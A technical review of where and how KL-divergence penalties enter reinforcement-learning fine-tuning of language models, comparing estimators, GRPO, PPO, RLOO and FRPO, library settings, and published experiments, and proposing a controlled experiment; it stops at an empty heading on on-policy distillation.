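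The same test included Schulman's $k_3$ formula, applied to the probability ratio of the whole response. Its standard deviation was 2.54, and numerical problems lowered its mean to 6.28. The ratio it adds becomes enormous when the fine-tuned model writes a review that is likely under the original model but not under the fine-tuned one. Choosing the best multiple of the added term avoided this problem but left the standard deviation at 0.16, no better than plain $k_1$.

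Amini and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on the same task with RLOO, using either sampled log-ratios or exact next-token KLs for the penalty. Over five runs each, the reward and the KL varied widely with sampled log-ratios and much less with exact KLs. They also trained 18 models by each method with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76 per cent were trained with exact KLs, as were 95 per cent of those with a KL below 5.

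Both methods estimate the same full gradient, so comparing them isolates noise far better than the experiment with the moving point does. The comparison shows that noise in the KL penalty can spoil training, and that this noise can be reduced without dropping the credit for future tokens. Amini and colleagues did not train with a local loss term, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would perform against one. The film reviews in their test are also much shorter than a reasoning model's responses.

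The extra arithmetic is modest because computing the model's next-token probabilities already requires a pass over the vocabulary at every position. The memory needed for both models' full next-token distributions is a greater obstacle.

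## What published recipes and training libraries compute

The choice of algorithm or library usually determines which gradient a training run follows. Tang and Munos observe that later papers borrow heavily from the loss published with GRPO, so a few early recipes determine much of what current code computes.

### InstructGPT-style PPO

KL penalties came to language models from stochastic optimal control, where they are normally part of the reward. Shah and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Jaques and colleagues with bringing them to sequence models. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues used the same penalty to train language models on rewards learned from human preferences.

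InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022, kept the penalty in the reward. *From Estimation to Optimization*, a summary of the paper by Liu and colleagues, writes out its reward for each token:

$$r_t=R\cdot\mathbf 1[t=T]-\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response. It equals $\pi_\theta$ at the first update on a batch, so the bracket is then the log-ratio $\delta_t$. The code computes these penalties once, after sampling, and treats them as constants during every update on that batch.

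GAE then computes advantages from these rewards, so InstructGPT-style PPO includes the future-KL term to a degree that depends on $\lambda$ and the critic.

PPO also limits a different distance, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Its updates use the importance ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

and PPO stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a narrow range around 1. This clipping keeps the policy near $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ while it trains on one batch. Only the penalty keeps it near the reference over the whole run.

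### GRPO

The DeepSeekMath paper of 2024 introduced GRPO, which replaces the critic with a comparison among $G$ responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,k_{3,i,t}\Big\},$$

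where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$ and $\epsilon$ sets the clipping range. The $k_3$ term sits outside the advantage. Just after sampling, when every ratio is 1, the weight on a token's score is $A_i-\beta(1-e^{-\delta_{i,t}})$, which contains no log-ratio from any other position.

The GRPO paper moves the penalty directly into the loss to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantage. This is a reason of convenience, and it does not imply that a token should go unpenalised for later divergence. GRPO does give earlier tokens credit for later rewards in its process-supervision version, where a grader scores individual reasoning steps. Lambert describes a token's advantage in that version as the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow.

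The $k_3$ weight is also distorted when the policy's probability for a token is far from the reference's. Suppose the policy gives a token 100 times the reference's probability, a log-ratio of 4.6. A gradient-correct loss would push the token down with weight $4.6\beta$, but $k_3$ pushes with weight $0.99\beta$, which stays below $\beta$ however large the ratio gets. If the reference instead gives the token 100 times the policy's probability, the $k_3$ weight is $-99\beta$ instead of $-4.6\beta$. *From Estimation to Optimization* points out this asymmetry. The policy rarely samples tokens to which it gives much less probability than the reference does, so the large weights appear as occasional spikes.

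### Settings in training libraries

In 2025, Tang and Munos named two open-source projects, Hugging Face's TRL and the Allen Institute for AI's Open Instruct, whose code appeared to differentiate token-level KL estimates. Code that does this computes at best the local KL gradient.

The verl library has an option that repairs the estimator while keeping it in the loss. Yao and colleagues call it $k_3{+}$, and it amounts to one line:

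```
kl = k2 - stop_gradient(k2) + stop_gradient(k3)
```

The two $k_2$ terms cancel in value, so the training log shows $k_3$. Only the first term has a derivative, so the optimiser follows the gradient of $k_2$. This is the correct next-token gradient, but it still omits the future-KL term. A user therefore cannot tell from a plot of the logged KL which gradient the optimiser follows.

Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward in three libraries.

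| Library | Settings for $k_1$ in the reward |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

They add that a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss term, so a configuration file written for one release may not have the same effect in another.

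These settings determine what goes into the reward, but the result also depends on the advantage estimator. GAE and RLOO pass later penalties back to earlier tokens, but with group normalisation, putting the KL penalty in the reward produces an update that matches the intended design of neither GRPO nor PPO.

A user can also add the KL estimate to both the reward and the loss. Shah and colleagues show that, with samples from the current policy, this gives the correct gradient for any unbiased estimator, up to a normalising factor. For $k_3$, the reward contributes $e^{-\delta}-1+\delta$ to the penalty on a token's own score, and the loss contributes $1-e^{-\delta}$. These add up to $\delta$, the correct value. The reward also includes the penalties from later tokens.

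### Why group normalisation changes the objective

Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO can't gain the future-KL term just by subtracting the penalty from each response's reward before computing advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation already changes what GRPO maximises.

Take one prompt, and let $P$ be the probability that the policy answers it correctly, earning a reward of 1 rather than 0. In a large group, the mean reward is close to $P$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. The average update is then

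$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{R-P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}\sum_t g_t\Big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt P\big).$$

The first equality holds because $P$ acts as a baseline, so its product with the scores averages to zero and only the gradient of the expected reward remains. The second equality follows from the chain rule. Yao and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Xiong and colleagues with noting this function earlier.

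GRPO without a penalty maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt P$ instead of the pass rate $P$. Raising the pass rate from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.020 to this function, whereas raising it from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.083. Small improvements on very easy or very hard prompts therefore count for more than equal improvements on prompts of medium difficulty.

Now let $D$ be the total log-ratio of a response and $K$ its average, the sequence-level KL for the prompt. Yao and colleagues take the intended objective to be $2\arcsin\sqrt P-\beta K$. If the code subtracts $\beta D$ from the reward and then normalises, the average update is instead

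$$\frac{\nabla_\theta P-\beta\,\nabla_\theta K}{\tilde\sigma},\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=P(1-P)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,D)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D).$$

The standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ now divides the KL gradient as well as the reward gradient, so the penalty's strength varies across prompts and during training, and $\beta$ no longer fixes it.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a distortion of the objective, which is true of the objective they chose. For a single prompt, however, the numerator is exactly the gradient of the ordinary objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL. The update on each prompt therefore has the right direction for maximising that ordinary objective, and the normalisation affects only the step length and the relative weight of different prompts.

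Normalisation can also make the steps too long near the optimum of the ordinary objective. At that optimum, $R-\beta D$ is the same for every response to a prompt, because the policy has raised the probability of each response exactly as far as its reward justifies. The standard deviation of the penalised rewards is then zero. As training approaches this point, normalisation divides by an ever smaller number and magnifies the remaining differences, when the updates should be shrinking.

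### A group in which every answer is correct

The same problem occurs far from the optimum whenever all responses in a group get the same reward. Suppose four responses are all correct and have total log-ratios of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their penalised rewards are $1-2\beta$, $1-3\beta$, $1-4\beta$ and $1-5\beta$, with mean $1-3.5\beta$ and standard deviation $1.118\beta$. Subtracting the mean leaves $1.5\beta$, $0.5\beta$, $-0.5\beta$ and $-1.5\beta$. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$ and gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

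These numbers are the same at $\beta=1$ and at $\beta=0.001$. Code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of one millionth makes no visible difference at either value. A group of wrong answers gives the same result, because only the differences between rewards matter.

If the first of the four answers were wrong, with $\beta=0.01$, the rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.42, and each extra unit of log-ratio would lower a response's advantage by 0.024. When all four answers are correct, each unit lowers it by 0.89, about 38 times as much. The penalty on a prompt therefore increases sharply when the policy improves enough to get all four answers right.

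Such groups are common. Yao and colleagues sample five responses per prompt, and at a pass rate of 90 per cent, 59 per cent of groups that size contain only correct answers. As the pass rate rises, the penalty determines the update at full strength more often, which may help to explain why their runs with the KL in GRPO's reward collapsed.

The problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation, not from subtracting the group mean. Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO, a variant by Liu and colleagues that omits this division, gives the same advantages as RLOO up to a constant factor. Under Dr. GRPO with $\beta=0.01$, the four correct responses would have advantages of +0.015, +0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, and $\beta$ would keep its usual meaning.

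One could also compute a penalised return at every position and normalise it across the group's responses at that position. Yao and colleagues reject this because the statistics would be too noisy. Their responses can run to 8,192 tokens, and if only one of five reaches a given position, there is nothing to compare it with. Even when all five reach it, the tokens there follow different prefixes.

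### FRPO

Yao and colleagues propose Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), which normalises only the task reward and then subtracts the penalty. The computation for each prompt is as follows.

```
sample G responses and compute their task rewards R[1..G]
mu, sigma = mean(R), std(R)

for each response i:
    A_task = (R[i] - mu) / (sigma + small_constant)
    S = 0
    for t = T[i] down to 1:
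        S = S + logp_policy[i,t] - logp_ref[i,t]
        A[i,t] = stop_gradient(A_task - beta * S)

update the policy with PPO's clipped loss, using A[i,t]
```

The inner loop is a reverse cumulative sum, so `S` at token $t$ is the sum of that token's log-ratio and all later ones. This is the return-to-go weighting that Theorem 4.1 gives for the reverse KL. The change takes about ten lines in an existing GRPO trainer. It needs no critic, and it needs no extra pass through either model because a trainer with a KL loss term already has the log-probabilities.

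The four correct responses have zero task advantage, and their first tokens receive weights of −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.05 when $\beta=0.01$. These weights scale with $\beta$, as a penalty should. They are all negative because FRPO subtracts no baseline from the KL sum, and the missing baseline makes the gradient noisier.

By default the sum uses $k_1$, which can be negative, so a later token that the reference favours more than the policy does reduces the penalty on earlier tokens. Yao and colleagues also describe a version with $k_3$, in which later tokens can only add to the penalty. The two versions have the same expected gradient if the token's own term stays as $\delta_t$. In their implementation notes, however, they replace every term of the sum with $k_3$, including the token's own, which brings back the error of using $k_3$ as a reward.

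FRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt P-\beta K$, so the relative weight of correctness and divergence still varies from prompt to prompt. A developer who wants to maximise $P-\beta K$ should use RLOO or Dr. GRPO with the KL in the reward instead.

### Importance ratios on the penalty

Moving the penalty into the advantage has another effect when the samples are slightly out of date. Yao and colleagues generate responses to 256 prompts at a time, split the responses into four parts, and make one update on each. By the second update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses.

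The importance ratio corrects for sampling the current token from the old policy. At any fixed prefix, averaging $\rho_t f(y_t)$ over tokens from the old policy gives the same result as averaging $f(y_t)$ over tokens from the current policy. In FRPO the ratio multiplies the whole advantage, so it corrects both the task reward and the penalty. GRPO's KL loss term has no such factor, so after the first update even a $k_2$ loss averages its gradient over the old policy's next-token distribution instead of the current policy's.

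The correction is partial, because the old policy also chose the prefix and all the later tokens. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, that product is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues cite the resulting variance as the reason to use token-level ratios in practice.

PPO's clipping also applies to the KL penalty when the penalty is part of the reward, which can be a drawback. If a token's combined advantage is positive and its ratio has already risen above $1+\epsilon$, PPO's loss is flat, so the token contributes no gradient from either the reward or the penalty. GRPO's separate KL loss term would still pull the token's probability towards the reference model's.

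### Two tests for a training program

The names of settings are not enough to determine what a program computes, so the code is worth testing directly. A simple test is to change the reference model's probability for the last token of a response and see whether the weight on the first token changes.

To run it, you take a short response and differentiate the program's loss with respect to each token's log-probability under the policy. The weight on a token's score is minus this derivative. You then lower the reference's log-probability for the last token by 1, keep everything else fixed, and compute the weights again. For the four-token response with log-ratios 0.1, 0, 0.8 and −0.1 and $\beta=0.1$, the weights change as follows, before any division by response length.

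| Recipe | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward, return-to-go or RLOO total | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| FRPO | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| PPO with $\lambda=0.95$ and a fixed critic | −0.086 | −0.100 |
| $k_2$ or $k_3{+}$ loss on each token | 0 | −0.100 |
| $k_3$ loss on each token | 0 | −0.070 |
| $k_1$ loss on each token | 0 | 0 |

A zero in the middle column means the program leaves out the future-KL term. If group normalisation comes after the penalty, the weights on the other responses in the group also change, and the size of every change depends on the group's rewards. With PPO, the direct effect on the first token may be too small to notice unless the response is short or $\lambda$ is 1.

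This check shows whether later log-ratios reach earlier tokens, but not whether the gradient is right. To test the gradient, one can take a model with few enough possible responses to list them all, and compare the program's average gradient with finite differences of the exact sequence-level KL. The binary-sequence model of Shah and colleagues is convenient because it has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a ten-token version has 1,024 possible responses.

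```
total = 0
for y in every possible response:
    total = total + stop_gradient(prob(y)) * program_loss(y)
program_gradient = derivative of total with respect to a

numeric_gradient = (exact_KL(a + h) - exact_KL(a - h)) / (2 * h)
```

The test sets the task reward to zero and $\beta$ to 1, so the loss contains only the penalty. It weights each response by its probability instead of sampling, so any disagreement beyond rounding error is a bias. It also needs group normalisation turned off and responses generated by the current policy, which makes every importance ratio 1.

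Many programs also divide by the number of tokens, which Lambert attributes to common practice rather than to the derivation of the loss. If all responses have the same length, multiplying by that length reverses the division.

In the two-token version compared earlier, the policy has $a=b=0$ and the reference has $a=0$, $b=1$. Changing the policy's $a$ to 0.01 gives an exact KL of 0.05913, and changing it to −0.01 gives 0.06103, so the slope is −0.095. A program with $k_1$ in the reward reproduces this slope, but one with a $k_2$ loss on each token does not.

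The comparison needs to cover every parameter. In this two-token model, both programs give the correct value of −0.125 for $b$, because $b$ affects only the last token and no later divergence depends on it. A program that puts $k_3$ in the reward passes the check on the first token's weight but fails this comparison, because its gradient for $a$ has the wrong sign.

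## Experiments in reinforcement learning with a task reward

A clean test of future credit would compare two training runs that differ only in whether later log-ratios count against earlier tokens. In the published experiments with a task reward, either both runs lack the future-KL term or they also differ in something else, such as the estimator or the treatment of stale samples. Those differences can also have large effects.

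### Changing only the estimator

Tang and Munos trained the 8B instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They sampled four answers per gradient estimate and gave a reward when the final answer matched the known one. They plotted the training reward against the sequence-level KL for several token-level losses. This plot is more informative than a learning curve, because a policy can often earn more reward just by moving further from the reference.

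At $\beta=0.001$, a $k_3$ loss and a loss with the correct next-token gradient produced similar curves, as they did at other values of $\beta$. The $k_1$ loss, which has no average pull towards the reference, had the highest KL at a given reward. The penalty therefore had some effect even at this small $\beta$, but choosing between the other two losses made little difference.

Tang and Munos suggest that this is because the policy stayed near the reference, where the two directions of the KL are almost equal. For a log-ratio of 0.1, for example, the $k_3$ loss puts a penalty weight of 0.095 on the token's score, and the correct loss puts 0.1. They expect that the two losses might produce different results with longer training and larger divergence.

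Both losses omit the future-KL term, so their agreement isn't evidence about placement. The term might still have been large, because it sums small divergences over hundreds of later tokens.

The estimator made a much bigger difference when Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. They used a slowly moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference. With a $k_3$ loss, the model's average accuracy over seven question-answering datasets was 34.8 per cent. They then tried an estimator that computes the contribution of the 32 most probable tokens exactly and samples one token to stand for the rest. The average rose to 36.4 per cent with the reverse KL and to 42.3 per cent with the forward KL.

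Adding a small term that moves probability away from the most probable tokens raised the reverse KL's result to 42.5 per cent. The gap between the two KL directions therefore probably came from how much entropy, or randomness, each leaves in the policy. The average varied by more than seven points across these losses, even though none of them gives earlier tokens credit for later divergence. In a study that changes both the estimator and the placement, a difference of this size could come from the estimator but look like an effect of placement.

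### $k_1$ in the reward against $k_3$ in the loss

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training problems, using RLOO's leave-one-out baseline and sampling five answers of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt. They tested the KL estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$, each in the reward and in the loss, at values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed completely or partly on both models at every $\beta$. This configuration passes later penalties back to earlier tokens, so including future credit does not correct a penalty whose local gradient is wrong.

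The $k_1$ loss was unstable on Llama at every $\beta$ except 0.1, and on Qwen at some values. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to noise, since the gradient of this loss averages to zero. The gradient of $\beta\delta_t$ is $\beta$ times the token's score, so the loss subtracts $\beta$ from the weight on every token, as if the baseline were too high by $\beta$.

Suppose that four of five answers to a prompt are correct. The leave-one-out advantage is 0.25 for each correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. With a $k_1$ loss at $\beta=1$, the weights become −0.75 and −2, so the update pushes down the probability of every sampled token, even in the correct answers. The loss term's contribution cancels out over many samples, but a batch contains only a limited number. At $\beta=0.05$ the weights are 0.20 and −1.05, so the disturbance is much smaller. Where training stayed stable, the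 results resembled those without a penalty, as expected from a term that cancels on average.

The other two configurations, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, trained stably. After 250 steps, Shah and colleagues compared them on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. They averaged accuracy over 32 answers per question and three seeds, though they don't make clear whether the seeds cover training or only evaluation. Scores were higher with $k_1$ in the reward, by the following relative amounts.

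| Model | Mathematics | Physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, $\beta=0.05$ | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These percentages are relative to the score with the $k_3$ loss, so a gain of 19.06 per cent would raise a score of 40 to about 47.6. Qwen gained more outside mathematics, but Llama gained more within it, so the results don't support a general claim that $k_1$ in the reward helps most on unfamiliar tasks.

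Moving from $k_3$ in the loss to $k_1$ in the reward corrects the gradient at each prefix and adds the future-KL term. Either change could have produced the gains. Testing a $k_2$ loss would have separated the two effects, but Shah and colleagues studied only estimators that are unbiased in value, which excludes $k_2$.

A shorter experiment on Qwen, with 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$, came closest to a control. It included configurations with the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the full sequence-level gradient for either $k_1$ or $k_3$. All three configurations with the correct gradient performed similarly and beat the $k_3$ loss. The best configuration was $k_1$ in the reward for mathematics and $k_3$ in both places for the other subjects.

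This makes it unlikely that the advantage is specific to $k_1$. But adding $k_3$ to the reward as well as the loss again changes two things at once, since it corrects the local gradient and also adds the penalties from later tokens.

The comparison also holds $\beta$ fixed but lets the divergence vary. Larger values of $\beta$ lowered the scores of both stable configurations. In a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best. On tasks like these, a configuration can score better simply because it restrains the policy less.

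To explain the difference in scores, Shah and colleagues tracked the forward KL and the entropy during training. The forward KL stayed lower with the $k_3$ loss, and the entropy stayed lower with $k_1$ in the reward. They conclude that neither observation directly explains the difference. The forward KL is a poor guide here because the $k_3$ loss pushes it down at each prefix, while the objective penalises the reverse KL.

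The lower entropy may matter more than they acknowledge. They sampled test answers at temperature 1, without sharpening the model's probabilities. At that temperature, a policy with lower entropy makes fewer random mistakes, which can raise its average accuracy even if it has learned nothing more. Repeating the test at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain remains.

They also compared the four configurations in asynchronous training, where the model that generates the answers lags behind the model being updated. With Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle at $\beta=0.005$, both $k_1$ in the reward and the $k_3$ loss stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B again scored higher with $k_1$ in the reward on every evaluation. However, asynchronous training adds another difference between the configurations, because the importance ratio usually multiplies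 a penalty in the reward but not a penalty in the loss.

### Adding future credit to GRPO

Yao and colleagues come closer to varying the future-KL term directly. Their method, FRPO, keeps GRPO's task advantage unchanged and subtracts the sum of the current and later log-ratios. They compared it with GRPO without a penalty, GRPO with a KL loss term, and GRPO with the KL included in the reward before group normalisation.

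The experiments used three Qwen3 base models, trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems with five answers per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. The largest model, 30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The main measure is pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct. The table gives results on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and an unweighted average over all six benchmarks.

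| Model | Benchmark | No penalty | KL loss term | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | AIME24 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| 1.7B | Average of six | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4B | AIME24 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| 4B | Average of six | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30B-A3B | AIME24 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| 30B-A3B | Average of six | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

All three models collapsed when the KL was in the reward. On the 30B model, FRPO beat the KL loss term on every benchmark, by 3 to 23 points. On the 4B model, the loss term scored higher on average, and by 8.7 points on the AIME25 competition problems. On the smallest model, FRPO scored slightly higher on average, but the loss term scored 7 points higher on AMC23, another set of competition problems.

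Yao and colleagues report a standard deviation for each score, such as 3.9 points for FRPO's 63.9. They used a bootstrap, resampling the evaluation data 1,000 times, so the deviations measure the uncertainty in scoring one trained model. They probably resampled the answers but not the problems, because the deviation they report on OlympiadBench is only 0.5 points. Drawing a different set of 674 problems for that test would change a score of 78 by about 1.6 points.

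The choice of problems matters most for the small benchmarks. On AIME24 each problem is worth 3.3 points, so FRPO leads by fewer than four problems on the 30B model and trails by fewer than two on the 4B model. But OlympiadBench is much larger, and scoring noise cannot explain FRPO's lead of nearly 15 points there on the 30B model.

Variation between training runs might explain the differences in the results. The results table has one row per method and model, apparently from a single training run each, and the bootstrap does not measure variation between random seeds. The results without FRPO give some reason for concern, because adding the KL loss term to plain GRPO raised the average by 9 points on the 4B model and lowered it by almost 3 on the 30B model. Either the effect of this penalty depends strongly on the model, or the runs vary a lot.

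Individual scores also changed considerably in an ablation on the 1.7B model. Using $k_3$ instead of $k_1$ in FRPO gave almost the same average, 52.4 against 52.2, but the AIME24 score rose by 5 points and the AIME25 score fell by nearly 9.

In another ablation, Yao and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the future-KL sum in the $k_3$ version. That sum is never negative, so it always pushes the policy in the same direction. Their baseline at token $i$ is the average next-token KL in the batch multiplied by $T-i$, the number of tokens still to come. The average over the six benchmarks fell to 47.9. They suggest the baseline was too coarse, but it is also biased, because a valid baseline can depend only on the prefix, and the final length $T$ depends on tokens the policy has not yet written at position $i$. Subtracting this baseline removes part of the penalty a token should receive for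 leading to a longer response.

Even if more seeds confirmed the result on the 30B model, it would still have several possible causes. FRPO used $\beta=0.01$, but Yao and colleagues list no KL weight for the other methods, so readers cannot check whether the penalties were equally strong. If the loss term used the usual $k_3$, its local gradient was also wrong. FRPO also multiplies the whole advantage by the importance ratio and applies PPO's clipping to it, while the separate loss term has neither.

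The importance ratio may matter especially for the 30B model. Yao and colleagues say that stale samples cause more trouble in mixture-of-experts models, and they credit FRPO with smoother training there. If FRPO performs better because it corrects the penalty for stale samples, a local penalty inside the advantage might perform better too.

Yao and colleagues' entropy results also fit poorly with those of Shah and colleagues. FRPO ended with higher entropy than the KL loss term, which Yao and colleagues link to its better pass@16. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, putting $k_1$ in the reward gave lower entropy than the $k_3$ loss. Both changes add the future-KL term, so either its effect on entropy is inconsistent or other differences between the studies outweigh it. The studies also use different performance measures. More varied answers help pass@16, which needs only one success in 16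 attempts, while more concentrated answers can help average accuracy.

### The case for leaving future credit out

Zhang and Ba prefer a token-wise loss term for reasoning and search tasks because the responses are long and the rewards are reliable. Length plausibly matters because a longer response adds more noisy log-ratios to each early token's weight. A program that checks answers is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so training presumably depends less on a penalty that keeps whole responses close to the reference.

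Zhang and Ba's evidence comes from the search-engine task. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 5.9 per cent. GRPO raised the average to 31.2 per cent. WARP, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2024, uses a sequence-level KL penalty and a moving-average reference, and it reached only 10.6 per cent. Zhang and Ba interpret the gap as support for token-level KL.

WARP and GRPO differ in much more than where the KL term is placed. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, and the version tested includes PPO-style clipping with a loosened upper limit. As published, WARP also merges the parameters of several separately trained policies, which GRPO does not do. Plain GRPO uses a fixed reference, while WARP uses a moving average. The closest match to WARP in the table is GRPO with a moving-average reference, which scores 34.8, but it removes only that last difference.

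WARP's score is also so low that its training seems to have barely progressed. When the reference follows the policy, both placements of the KL penalty have the same stationary points as training without a penalty, so the placement should mainly affect the path and speed of learning. Excess noise could slow learning, but so could a learning rate or $\beta$ poorly suited to the task.

Zhang and Ba also trained a PPO baseline, which averaged 30.3, close to GRPO. If that baseline followed the usual convention of putting the KL in the reward, it gave earlier tokens at least some credit for later divergence without failing, so WARP's failure would need a different explanation.

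Their position has an older precedent in robot control. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for such tasks, adds an entropy bonus to both the policy update and the rewards from which the critic learns. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022), Yu, Zhang and Xu removed the bonus from the critic's rewards but kept it in the policy update, so the agent no longer received credit for later entropy. Performance and robustness were comparable or better. They also found that the entropy reward could make the agent too optimistic or too pessimistic in tasks whose episodes can end early.

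A KL penalty has a similar effect. Its expected value at every prefix is zero or more, so a longer response has a larger expected penalty. With a next-token KL of 0.005, for example, 4,000 extra tokens add 20 to the expected sum. At $\beta=0.01$, that lowers the objective by 0.2, which is noticeable next to a task reward of 1. This penalty is part of the sequence-level objective, but a developer who wants long reasoning may not want it. The analogy with robot control is limited because soft actor-critic learns its values from stored experience, while RLOO and FRPO sum the log-ratios of each new response.

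### Why KL in the reward was stable in one study and collapsed in the other

Shah and colleagues found that $k_1$ in the reward trained stably and scored best, while Yao and colleagues found that KL in the reward made every model collapse. The most likely reason for the difference is how each study computed advantages. Neither study tested this by changing only the normalisation, so the explanation is an inference.

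The RLOO and GRPO set-ups both used 256 prompts per batch, five answers per prompt, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a sampling temperature of 1. RLOO only subtracts the average reward of the other answers, whereas GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation after the penalty has been included in the reward.

In the earlier group of four correct answers, the small constant in the denominator was negligible, so this division cancelled $\beta$ and gave the penalty full strength. Yao and colleagues note that GRPO code typically skips a prompt when all its answers earn the same reward. Including the penalty in the reward makes the rewards differ slightly, so the prompt stays in the batch.

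This can cause trouble from the first few updates, when the policy has hardly changed. Suppose that the answers to a prompt are all wrong and that their total log-ratios differ by about 0.001. At $\beta=0.01$, their penalised rewards differ by about 0.00001. That is ten times larger than a constant of 0.000001 added to the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of nearly full size. Hard prompts then produce strong updates unrelated to solving the problem.

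Some other differences seem less likely to have caused the collapse. Too large a $\beta$ doesn't seem to be the cause, since Shah and colleagues trained stably with values up to 1. Stale samples aren't a sufficient cause either. Yao and colleagues made four updates on each batch, but training with $k_1$ in the reward remained stable when Shah and colleagues did the same.

The asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues give further support. They used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and $k_1$ in the reward was stable with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. On the same 30B model, Yao and colleagues also tried KL in the reward with GAE, which does not use the group's standard deviation either. They report that it performed worse than FRPO, but they do not describe a collapse.

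The runs also differ in their models, training problems and maximum response length. One could test the explanation by repeating the collapsed runs with only one change, which is to compute the standard deviation from the task rewards alone. The penalty would then keep the strength set by $\beta$. If training still collapsed, the normalisation would not be the main cause.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

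Comparing a $k_2$ loss on each token with a $k_1$ reward that uses the return-to-go, with everything else equal, would settle the question. On samples from the current policy, both give the correct local gradient, so the only difference is that the return-to-go also includes the log-ratios of later tokens.

FRPO's code needs only one changed line to run both versions. Inside the loop that works backwards through the response, the sum becomes

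```
S = logp_policy[i,t] - logp_ref[i,t] + c * S
```

With $c=0$, each token receives only its own penalty, as with a $k_2$ loss, while $c=1$ gives ordinary FRPO. The importance ratio and clipping apply to the penalty in the same way in both versions, because both include it in the advantage. Values of $c$ between 0 and 1 give the discounted sum that Fu and colleagues tested on their moving point.

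The cleanest test would make only one update per batch, so that all importance ratios equal 1. Replacing GRPO's task advantage with RLOO's would make the target the ordinary objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the sequence-level KL. Dividing the loss by a fixed number of tokens, instead of by each response's length, would remove a second way for length to change the weights.

The version with $c=1$ adds both credit and noise, and a third version could separate their effects. It would add to each token's own log-ratio the later log-ratios from a different response to the same prompt. The two responses are sampled independently, so the borrowed sum doesn't depend on which token was chosen, and its product with the score averages to zero. It therefore adds no credit, but roughly as much noise as the real sum. Comparing this version with $c=0$ would show how much the noise hurts, and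 comparing it with $c=1$ would show how much the credit helps.

The experiment should cover a range of $\beta$ and compare rewards at equal sequence-level KL, as Tang and Munos do in their plots. A comparison at equal $\beta$ can mislead. In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, training with the loss term gave more reward at equal $\beta$ but less at equal KL.

Training must also run long enough for the policy to move well away from the reference, because the two placements differ little when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of rewards. Response length and entropy are worth recording because the future-KL term can change both, and either can affect benchmark scores.

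Finally, each version needs several training seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, eight runs per version give a standard error of 1 point on the difference between two versions, so a true difference of 2 points would be barely detectable. With only one run of each, the worse version could easily score higher.

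## Experiments in on-policy distillation

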